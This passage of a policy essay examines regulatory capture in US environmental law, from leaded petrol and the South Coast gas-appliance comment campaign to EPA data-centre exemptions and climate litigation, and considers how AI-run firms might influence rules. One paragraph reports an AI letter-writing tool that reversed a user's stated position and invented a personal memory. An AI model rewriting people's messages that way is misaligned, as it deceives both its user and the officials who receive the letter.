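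The theory fits pollution rules less well. Stigler was mainly writing about rules that an industry wants, such as a licence that keeps out newcomers, whereas most polluters would prefer a weaker emissions limit or none. Congress has also overridden regulated industries, deregulating air fares in 1978 and trucking in 1980 even though most airlines and truckers had done well under the old rules and fought to keep them.

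Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture far more often than they show it. In their view, anyone alleging it should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this. A rule that pleases an industry meets none of these requirements by itself. Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which firms push an agency to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. This version fits environmental law better than Stigler's.

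*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms, in five categories, through which the AI industry influences its own regulation. They include lobbying, the revolving door (officials taking industry jobs, or the reverse), speculative studies and bribery. The researchers counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. A law-following AI system would have to avoid only a few of the 27, such as bribery and disregarding existing law. Most of the others are usually legal.

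The count is weak evidence of how common capture is, and the list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what to look for. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum because they concerned capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying turned up in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the choice of articles shaped the result. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture or its effect on policy. Some of their labels, such as "playing victim" for companies that complain of unfair rules, would fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

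### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol comes closer to that standard, because the industry controlled the evidence for decades and left a record of how it did so. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell it. General Motors was paying the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes, under an agreement that let Ethyl comment on and approve the findings before publication.

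In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Within days the Bureau announced that its animal tests had found no danger from the exhaust. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol anyway, and Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated.

The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that slower harm might appear later. It urged the government to keep studying the question, but the government left that work to the industry. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was funded largely by industry. Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted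 what they took in, and that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Critics could seldom do so because few others had the funds to study the question.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, which required learning how to keep stray lead out of the samples. Patterson found far more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 Patterson argued that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people and mistaken their shared lead levels for normal. The American Petroleum Institute stopped supporting Patterson's research.

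Leaded petrol lost its market because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required large cuts in other exhaust gases. General Motors, which had helped to create leaded petrol, now needed unleaded fuel, and EPA required larger filling stations to sell it from 1974. EPA also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four in 1976.

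An independent national health survey then settled much of the argument. It took blood samples from thousands of Americans between 1976 and 1980, and found that the average lead level fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. In 1982 EPA was considering looser limits for refiners but tightened them instead. In 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90% in the lead allowed in each gallon of leaded petrol, after its economists estimated that the benefits would be several times the cost. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

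The officials of the 1920s had weak evidence and let the product's seller supply the rest, though they were not obviously corrupt. An AI-run firm could also lawfully arrange to supply the missing evidence. AI would have helped Kehoe's critics find the flaw in his comparisons, but its analysis could not have replaced the seawater and blood samples. Islanded power plants that do not measure their emissions continuously will leave a similar gap in the evidence.

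### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, spent about two years on two rules to shift sales towards electric models. Its staff first proposed requiring zero-emission equipment, starting with new buildings in 2026, but dropped that after industry groups objected to the cost, according to KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025). The final version would have still allowed gas appliances but charged manufacturers a fee on each one, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. It also set a target for electric models to make up 90% of sales by 2036.

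The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and 10,000 cases of asthma. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*, published just before the vote, describes how a coalition including the gas utility SoCalGas had already weakened and delayed the rules. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected them 7–5. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options.

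The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company. He has not said who paid for the campaign.

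District staff became suspicious because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written, and several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about theirs.

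Those replies cannot show how much of the campaign was fake. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with a fake share of about 15% to 95%. If everyone who stayed silent had in fact written in, the share would be three in 172, or roughly 350 of the 20,000 messages. The district drew no conclusion, but some later accounts were less careful. A coalition of California cities and counties told legislators that "many" of the people contacted had denied signing.

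CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the company had approached more than half a million people from its "database of advocates", and that the three might have forgotten their messages after so long. Twenty thousand emails from half a million people is a response rate of about 4%, which a persistent campaign could plausibly get from people who had joined earlier ones. Clevinger also said that AI did not write the letters, though the company offers AI letter-writing and uses AI elsewhere in its product. Klink argued that the district had poorly explained to residents what the rules would cost, and that the campaign had told them and made it easy to respond.

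If the campaign worked as described, it was lawful mass advocacy. A group may pay to find people who agree with it, give them a draft and let them send it, as environmental groups also do. Any message sent without its supposed sender's agreement was impersonation, whether or not AI wrote it.

Some tools make it harder to tell whether a message reflects its sender's views. In *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'*, an archival producer describes testing a campaign website that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general about a film studio merger. The producer typed a message in favour of blocking the merger. The software produced a letter asking the attorney general to stop opposing it, and added a memory of unemployment that the producer had never described. The letter would have gone out only if the producer pressed send, which would technically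 have been consent, but a busier person might have sent it without reading it.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with reason to boast, said in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them, so even a small effect could have been decisive.

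The board had other reasons to reject the rules. Almost 40 local governments opposed them, and members worried about household costs and the power grid. The day before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue if the board passed them. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early version of the newspaper's story, adds that a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the meeting, some on each side. Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) is a press release in which county supervisors who sit on the air board credited more than 250 people with speaking out and defeating the measure.

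Board members who voted no denied that the gas industry had swayed them and said they were responding to their constituents. But the emails purported to come from constituents, so they may still have influenced the members. Nobody has published evidence that could separate the effect of the emails from that of other pressures on the board.

The number of comments probably matters more to a board like South Coast's than to EPA. A federal agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in the comments it receives, so 20,000 copies of one argument should count for little more than one. Many of the South Coast board's members are mayors, council members or county supervisors, who have to win elections and so take notice when thousands of residents seem angry.

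Officials were slow to investigate. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (March 2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to look into this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area campaign sent emails through another platform, Speak4, and ten people said they had never written the letters in their names. The group behind it denied using AI. No formal investigation had opened by mid-March 2026, and no prosecutor has publicly reported a finding. In November the Bay Area Air District delayed its own ban on new gas water heaters by a year, to 2028, and added exemptions, citing affordability, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Air District delays ban on natural gas water heaters*.

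The legislature moved faster. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) describes how the South Coast case led to Senate Bill 1159. CiviClick says it supports the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also provides that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records under several state laws. People may still use AI to write their own comments, in ordinary volumes.

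If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast letters, this law's new offence might not have covered them even if some were forged, though older laws on fraud or identity theft might. Corporations and limited liability companies also remain "persons" under the public records law that the bill amends, so a company could still request records in its own name with an AI system making every decision. In *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of the pending bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill's effect was unclear because no agency treated AI systems as people in the first place. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, fearing that officials would label inconvenient requests as AI and ignore them.

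An AI-run firm that obeyed such laws could still get many real people to send letters, using the methods that won petition signatures in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Exemptions and permits for data centres

Most of the changes that EPA made or considered for data centres in 2025 and 2026 involved no mass comments. Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (10 September 2026) listed four measures. The table also includes the exemptions that EPA invited companies to request in 2025.

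| Instrument | What it changes | Who decides | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Up to two years' relief from limits on toxic air pollutants | The president | No data-centre exemption known |
| Guidance | Takes most islanded plants out of the Acid Rain Program | A senior EPA official | Issued in July 2026 |
| Rule on construction | Lets developers build more before they have an air permit | EPA | Proposed in May 2026 |
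| Rule on turbines | Could treat some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment | EPA | Under consideration; groundwork laid in January 2026 |
| Rule on public notice | Ends the federal duty to consult the public on permits for smaller sources | EPA, then each state | Proposed |

In March 2025 EPA invited companies to email requests for presidential exemptions from certain Clean Air Act standards. Under section 112 of the Act, the president may grant an exemption if the technology to comply is not available and the exemption serves national security. Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules* draws on hundreds of the resulting letters, which Grist obtained through a records request. Most came from older industries such as coal power, oil refining and steel, but two came from data-centre developers.

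Novva, which was building a campus near Salt Lake City, asked to run 96 diesel generators without limits for two years while it finished a gas plant. Its state permit allowed them to run for only 42 hours a year. The company argued that an exemption would help secure America's "AI supremacy", but it never got an answer. Its chief executive, Wes Swenson, said the company had learned of the offer when its "webcrawlers picked it up", so software had already done the monitoring part of a lobbyist's job.

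Thunderhead Energy Solutions asked for exemptions for 11 data centres that would use 23 gigawatts in total. Its founder wrote that ordinary permitting "would prevent timely deployment of urgently needed computing capacity", according to Argus Media. The outcome is not public. In the subject line of one email, preserved in a reply from EPA (2025), the company asked for relief from New Source Review, the permit programme for large new sources of pollution. A signed exemption would probably not have given Thunderhead or Novva all it wanted, because neither New Source Review nor Novva's state limits on nitrogen oxides fall under section 112, which covers toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene.

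Other industries did much better. ProPublica counted more than 180 facilities that had received a two-year pause, and reports that EPA said its air quality experts played no meaningful part in the choices. When Grist asked who had decided, EPA and the White House each pointed to the other. The public learned who had applied only after campaign groups and reporters requested the records, and in some cases sued for them. A firm using this route avoided both a public comment period and review by the agency's engineers.

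EPA's proposed rules have to go through notice and comment, so opponents at least get to see them. The construction proposal would let a developer build more of a data centre before the state has ruled on its emissions. EPA says this would avoid delay. It would also make state officials less likely to refuse a permit, even though the legal test would stay the same, because refusing one for a half-finished campus would strand hundreds of millions of dollars and anger people expecting jobs there.

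The limits on a gas turbine's emissions depend partly on how the turbine is classified. EPA's rule of January 2026 set lighter limits for turbines that stay at one site for no more than two years. The rule would also exclude portable turbines if EPA later wrote standards for them as "nonroad" engines, the category that includes bulldozers. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Axios that senior people at EPA had described work on such standards as already under way and driven by concern for data centres. EPA did not confirm this and referred the reporters to the January rule, in which it had acknowledged worries about many temporary turbines running in one place. The xAI lawsuit depends partly on the same classification.

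The proposal on public notice affects permits for minor sources. One of the San Antonio permits that campaign groups are challenging limits nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, just under the 50 tons at which a source there counts as major. The plant may have been sensibly designed to qualify for the simpler permit, as a company is entitled to do, or the limit may support the groups' claim that the developers split up a larger project. Neighbours can raise that question in time only if they hear about the permit before the state issues it. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* explains that states could still choose to consult the public, but EPA would no longer require it.

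EPA says all these steps speed up construction without weakening environmental protection. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, supports faster permitting but did not answer Axios's questions about particular measures. The exemption letters name the firms that asked, but it is harder to tell who asked for what in the proposed rules. The evidence for capture is therefore incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The evidence that the policy conflicts with public opinion is better, since about 70% of Americans said in a Gallup poll that they would oppose a data centre in their area.

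Most of these measures depend on a definition or threshold, such as what counts as a generator, construction or a mobile engine. The kind of AI tool that searches bills for a client could also search regulations for more such definitions and thresholds, but the client would still need an official willing to agree.

### Agencies that draft with AI

Agencies have begun to use AI in their own rulemaking. The US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of regulations and presented the plan to staff in December 2025. It aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, which often takes months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough".

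Officials have used AI to cut rules as well. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and hoped to eliminate half of them. The housing department had already used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool made mistakes, in several places labelling a rule as a misreading of the law when the rule was correct.

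An AI model could help a regulator that wants to protect people. Small state agencies often lack the staff to update old limits or answer a long industry comment, and a model can quickly write a first draft of either. It could compare a firm's claims about costs with what the firm told its investors. It could also group 20,000 emails by argument within minutes and flag those sent from a single address, which might have alerted the South Coast board before it voted.

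But staff also find problems with a rule while drafting it. An engineer setting a limit for turbines may notice that the test data came from new machines, or that nobody measured emissions at start-up. An official who receives a finished draft with a fluent justification may not look for such gaps, especially with a 30-day target. Industry wrote much of the technical material on pollution controls. If the model learned mostly from such documents, its draft may repeat the industry's assumptions even if nobody lobbied for them.

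If an agency relied on a model to summarise comments, firms would adapt their comments to it. A firm could run a draft through similar software, see which points the summary left out, and rewrite them. No law forbids writing clearly for a machine reader. Residents who wrote their own letters would not know to do this, so their points would be more likely to be missing from the summary that officials read.

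Faster drafting by agencies also gives people outside them more proposals to respond to in the same amount of time. Federal agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments, which suits an agency that produces a few major rules a year. If EPA proposed ten changes to air permits in one month, a firm with AI could respond to all of them, while a neighbourhood group that meets once a week would have time for only one.

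## Changing what the law means through the courts

A firm that fails to persuade an agency can still sue it. A court can strike down an emissions limit, suspend it, or rule that Congress never allowed it. Panels of three judges hear most federal appeals, so two votes can be enough to change what a statute means.

### Bringing a case

Only a party with standing can sue. In federal court, this means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. A firm that has to buy a new filter meets this test easily, while a neighbour has to show that smoke from the plant reaches them. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's vehicle standards because cleaner cars burn less fuel, even though the standards bind carmakers.

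A company run by an AI system can sue in its own name, although the AI system cannot, and a costly rule injures the company no matter who makes its decisions. Federal courts require companies to appear through a licensed lawyer, so an AI-run firm would need at least one human lawyer willing to sign its filings.

Which court hears a case can affect who gets to take part. In March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee, a federal panel that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act, exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf. Environmental groups and oil interests both challenged the decision, and their petitions ended up together in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the court let the American Petroleum Institute join the case but refused to let the Center for Biological Diversity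 join. The environmental groups then withdrew their petitions, and a trial court in Washington dismissed their separate suits because only appeals courts may review such exemptions. No remaining party is asking the Fifth Circuit to strike down the exemption. In January 2027 the court will hear from oil and gas interests and the government about whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption.

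Challengers often ask for a stay, an order that suspends a rule while the case continues. A stay can save a firm money even if the firm expects to lose. Suppose a rule would cost a firm $1 million a month and the case will last two years. With a 20% chance of a stay for the whole period, the firm can expect to save $4.8 million by suing. Without a stay, a firm may win only after it has already paid to comply. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had wrongly ignored costs when it decided to regulate mercury from power plants, but by then most plants had already complied.

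The two sides can also settle. In 2010 EPA settled with several states and environmental groups by agreeing to write greenhouse gas limits for power plants. Critics in industry call this "sue and settle", but firms can use it too when they have allies running an agency. A settlement usually cannot repeal a rule, because repeal requires public notice and comment. An agency that dislikes its own rule may instead stop defending it in court. Industry groups and Republican-led states challenged the soot limit that EPA set in 2024, and in November 2025 EPA asked the court to strike it down. If a court grants such a request, the rule is removed without public comment.

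The most lasting way to weaken a law through the courts is to win a narrower reading of it. The Clean Water Act protects "the waters of the United States". In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), an Idaho couple wanted to build a house on land that EPA considered a protected wetland. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a donor-funded group that defends property rights, represented them for free. Congress had not changed the Act's wording, but the Supreme Court limited it to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. EPA later estimated that up to 63% of the country's wetlands by area could lose federal protection.

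### Greenhouse gases in the Supreme Court

The Clean Air Act doesn't say outright whether EPA may limit greenhouse gases to slow climate change, so the answer has depended largely on judges. Environmental groups petitioned EPA in 1999 to limit the gases from new cars, and EPA refused in 2003. Twelve states, several cities and a group of environmental organisations sued, and taxpayers and donors paid for the case.

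In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled for Massachusetts and the other petitioners by five votes to four. It held that the state had standing because rising seas were taking coastal land it owned, and that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The ruling allowed EPA to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new cars and required it to give scientific reasons if it still refused. In December 2009, EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and EPA made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

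The next big case concerned the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's 2015 limits for power plants. EPA had set them assuming that utilities would move generation from coal to gas and renewables. West Virginia, other states and coal companies sued. Taxpayers paid the states' legal costs, though fossil fuel companies also donate to the Republican Attorneys General Association, which helps elect many of the officials who bring such suits.

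In February 2016 the Supreme Court stayed EPA's Clean Power Plan before any lower court had ruled on it, and the plan never took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected the plan's approach by six votes to three. It relied on the major questions doctrine, which says an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political importance. EPA could still require each plant to run more cleanly, but it could not base emissions limits on shifting electricity generation from coal plants to other sources.

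The ruling had little direct effect on emissions, because by 2019 the power industry had already reached the cut that the plan required by 2030. It did more to limit later rules. In September 2026, EPA repealed most of the 2024 power plant limits, partly on the grounds that making coal plants burn 40% natural gas would be unlawful generation shifting, as National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) explains. EPA also concluded that nobody had adequately demonstrated carbon capture at the 90% rate the limits assumed.

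*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when several family-owned fishing companies sued over a federal agency's requirement that herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitor their catch. The companies' lawyers worked for free through Cause of Action Institute, a group with close ties to the political network of the industrialist Charles Koch. Koch's company owns oil refineries, so it had a far larger stake in the legal principle than in the fishing rule.

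Since *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. *Chevron* itself was a win for industry because it upheld the Reagan-era EPA's lenient definition of a pollution source. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended this deference by six votes to three and told judges to find the best reading for themselves. That is why EPA called its July 2026 interpretation of the Acid Rain Program the "best" reading of the Act, though courts don't have to accept it.

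The change can hurt polluters as well. A week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire in May 2025, the Department of Energy used a power meant for emergencies to order it to stay open. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to most national environmental rules, struck down one of the orders keeping the plant open. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant Retirement* (2026) notes that judges now decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. The department had issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the following two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. If obeying an order requires a plant to break an environmental law, the statute behind these orders protects the plant's owner from liability, even if a court later cancels the order.

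*Loper Bright* also makes a court victory last longer. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could often return to a broader reading of an unclear statute. Now, once a court rules that a narrow reading is best, a later EPA cannot choose another. Only Congress, a higher court, or the same court reversing itself can restore the broader reading.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA finalised its repeal of the 2009 finding on 12 February 2026 and published it on 18 February. It also repealed every federal greenhouse gas limit for cars and trucks. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA justified the repeal by arguing that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that limiting their emissions would be costly and futile.

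In the 2025 proposal, EPA had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. Two environmental groups sued over the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership. The final repeal rests mainly on legal arguments. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) notes that EPA relied partly on *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*.

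Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day the repeal was published, and 18 young people brought their own case. A coalition of 24 states, ten cities and five counties sued in March. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side. The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) shows that the court let two fuel trade groups join the case to defend the repeal, and that a carmakers' association opposed the young people's request for a stay.

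Oil companies were less united than this suggests. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate pollution*, reports that the American Petroleum Institute and other major groups had not fought to end the finding, because a patchwork of state laws and damages suits might replace federal rules. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor and former Obama official, thinks the industry would prefer a weak EPA to one with no authority over the gases.

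On 5 October 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused the young people's request to stay the EPA's repeal of its climate endangerment finding (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). They had estimated that less efficient cars sold during the litigation would emit an extra 942.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of annual US energy emissions (Guillén, 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*). The estimate comes from one side, and the total depends on how long the case lasts and what carmakers sell. But those cars would stay on the road even if the challengers won in 2028.

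As of early December 2026, the repeal is in force and no court has ruled on whether it is lawful. The table also covers power plants, where health groups sued in September and a coalition of states and cities led by New York sued on 1 October.

| Source | Federal greenhouse gas limits | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| New cars and trucks | None | Whether the February repeal is lawful |
| Existing coal, oil and gas steam plants | None, since the repeal took effect on 16 November | Whether that repeal is lawful |
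| New gas turbines | Efficiency and cleaner-fuel limits from 2024, but no carbon capture requirement | Whether EPA will adopt its proposal to end all power plant limits |
| New coal-fired steam plants | Limits from 2015, based on partial carbon capture | The same proposal |

EPA's case is hard to win in the D.C. Circuit, which has to follow *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The challengers can also point to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, in which Congress described greenhouse gases as air pollutants for several new programmes under the Clean Air Act. EPA's prospects are better in the Supreme Court, which can overrule its own decision. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court. Three of the four dissenters remain, and three more conservatives have joined them.

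Timing also matters. Some challengers asked the court to wait while EPA considered their complaint that it had never let the public comment on the modelling behind its futility argument, but EPA opposed the delay. A lawyer at Earthjustice told Nilsen that the litigation would take a few years, and that by 2029 a new administration might refuse to defend the repeal. Even a quick win for EPA could lead to further delay. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), expects that if a friendly three-judge panel upheld the repeal, the full D.C. Circuit would almost certainly rehear the case, probably with less sympathy for EPA.

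If the Supreme Court eventually agrees that the Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, no future administration could use the Act to limit them. Supporters of limits would need a new statute, which would have to get through the same veto points that stopped Waxman-Markey.

### The xAI turbines

Citizens can use the same courts to enforce the law against a polluter. For example, the NAACP has sued xAI, now owned by SpaceX, over a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers the company's Colossus 2 data centre. Two non-profit law groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, represent the NAACP. Earthjustice's clients pay nothing because donors fund its work.

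The complaint described at least 27 turbines, installed between August and December 2025, that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By October 2026 there were 69, which the NAACP said could emit more than 5,000 tons. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary".

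To support its June request to end the suit, the Justice Department said that the US military used a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in its operations in Iran. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it. She considered the national security concerns irrelevant to whether the department could end the suit. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her view that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act.

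On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the judge found that the NAACP had standing and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution plan. The state regulator's letter did not bind the court. The judge also found that citizen suits were constitutional, because people who bring them sue for harm to themselves and do not exercise the president's powers.

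These rulings don't yet make xAI liable. At the start of November, the court had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines while the case continued. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit. Arnold & Porter sees substantial implications for citizen suits in general (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

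The turbines may be gone before the case ends. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that the company plans to remove all 69 by July 2027, when a permanent plant with permits should replace them. The NAACP could still win penalties, which can exceed $100,000 a day for each violation. But xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, and a firm that size might accept even a large fine in order to start early. A law-following AI system would not weigh a fine against an early start, though it might have trusted the regulator's letter.

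### Suits over climate damage

When no rule limits an emission, the people it harms may still be able to sue for compensation. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy, alleging that the companies had deceived the public about climate change and added to local damage. The suit relies on Colorado law, including the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Boulder's lawyers include EarthRights International, a non-profit. About two dozen municipalities and nine states have brought similar cases, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026).

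The companies say that Boulder is trying to use one state's law to control emissions around the world. Boulder answers that it wants money for injuries in Colorado and does not ask the court to limit anyone's emissions. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case go ahead in May 2025, but Maryland's highest court dismissed three similar suits in 2026.

The US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder County* on 5 October 2026, with the federal government supporting the companies. The Court may not settle the main dispute. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) reports that Justices Thomas, Sotomayor and Jackson questioned whether the Colorado ruling was final enough to review. Justice Alito is not taking part, so the Court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder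 climate lawsuit* (2026) reports that no decision is expected until spring 2027.

The repeal of the endangerment finding complicates the companies' defence. In 2011 the Supreme Court barred a federal nuisance suit against power companies because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating their greenhouse gases. If the Clean Air Act does not give EPA that job, it is harder to argue that the Act bars state suits. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* (2026) reports that some commentators make this argument. The companies can still fall back on their claim that the Constitution prevents one state from imposing its law on an interstate problem.

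A legislature could end the dispute by passing a liability shield, a law that bars a type of lawsuit. In June 2025, 16 Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to consider one for energy companies, modelled on a 2005 law that protects gun makers. The gun law also ended suits already before the courts. Republican lawmakers have since proposed climate shields in Congress and in several states. A federal shield would have to get through Congress, where negotiators removed legal protection for MTBE makers from the 2005 energy bill.

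As in Coase's example of the rancher, the dispute is over who pays for the damage. If Boulder wins, the companies may keep selling oil but have to pay for some of the damage. If the companies win, or get a liability shield, the loss stays with Boulder's taxpayers.

### Compensation for investors

Foreign investors can also win compensation from a government over its environmental rules. Many trade and investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a state before a panel of arbitrators, usually three, instead of in the state's own courts. The company typically argues that a new rule destroyed the value of its investment or broke a promise of fair treatment.

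Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to produce oil at Ombrina Mare, a field off Italy's Adriatic coast. After local protests, Italy banned oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the shore and refused the company a production permit. Rockhopper brought a claim against Italy under the Energy Charter Treaty. Italy had left the treaty, but it still protected existing investments for another 20 years. In August 2022 the arbitrators awarded Rockhopper €190 million plus interest. A specialist litigation funder had paid for the claim in return for a share of any proceeds.

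The award let Italy keep its ban on the drilling but required it to pay the company €190 million. This put Italy's coast under what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, in which the state can protect the sea if it pays the company. A rich country can afford that sum, but the prospect of such an award could discourage a poorer one from passing a ban.

In June 2025 a review committee annulled the award because one arbitrator had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings. The annulment did not settle whether Italy had treated Rockhopper fairly, and the rules allow a company in this position to file again. Investors can also lose on the merits. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of MTBE, claimed $970 million from the United States after California banned the additive. It lost in 2005 and had to pay about $4 million in costs.

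An AI-run firm could use this route if it had a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty. It would need to plan ahead, because arbitrators have rejected claims by companies that moved their investments between countries after a dispute became foreseeable.

### What AI changes

Most of the cost of a lawsuit pays for skilled reading and writing, much of which AI can do. Suppose a challenge to a rule costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of success. It is worth bringing only if the rule would cost the firm more than $10 million. If AI cut the cost of the challenge to $200,000, that threshold would fall to $2 million.

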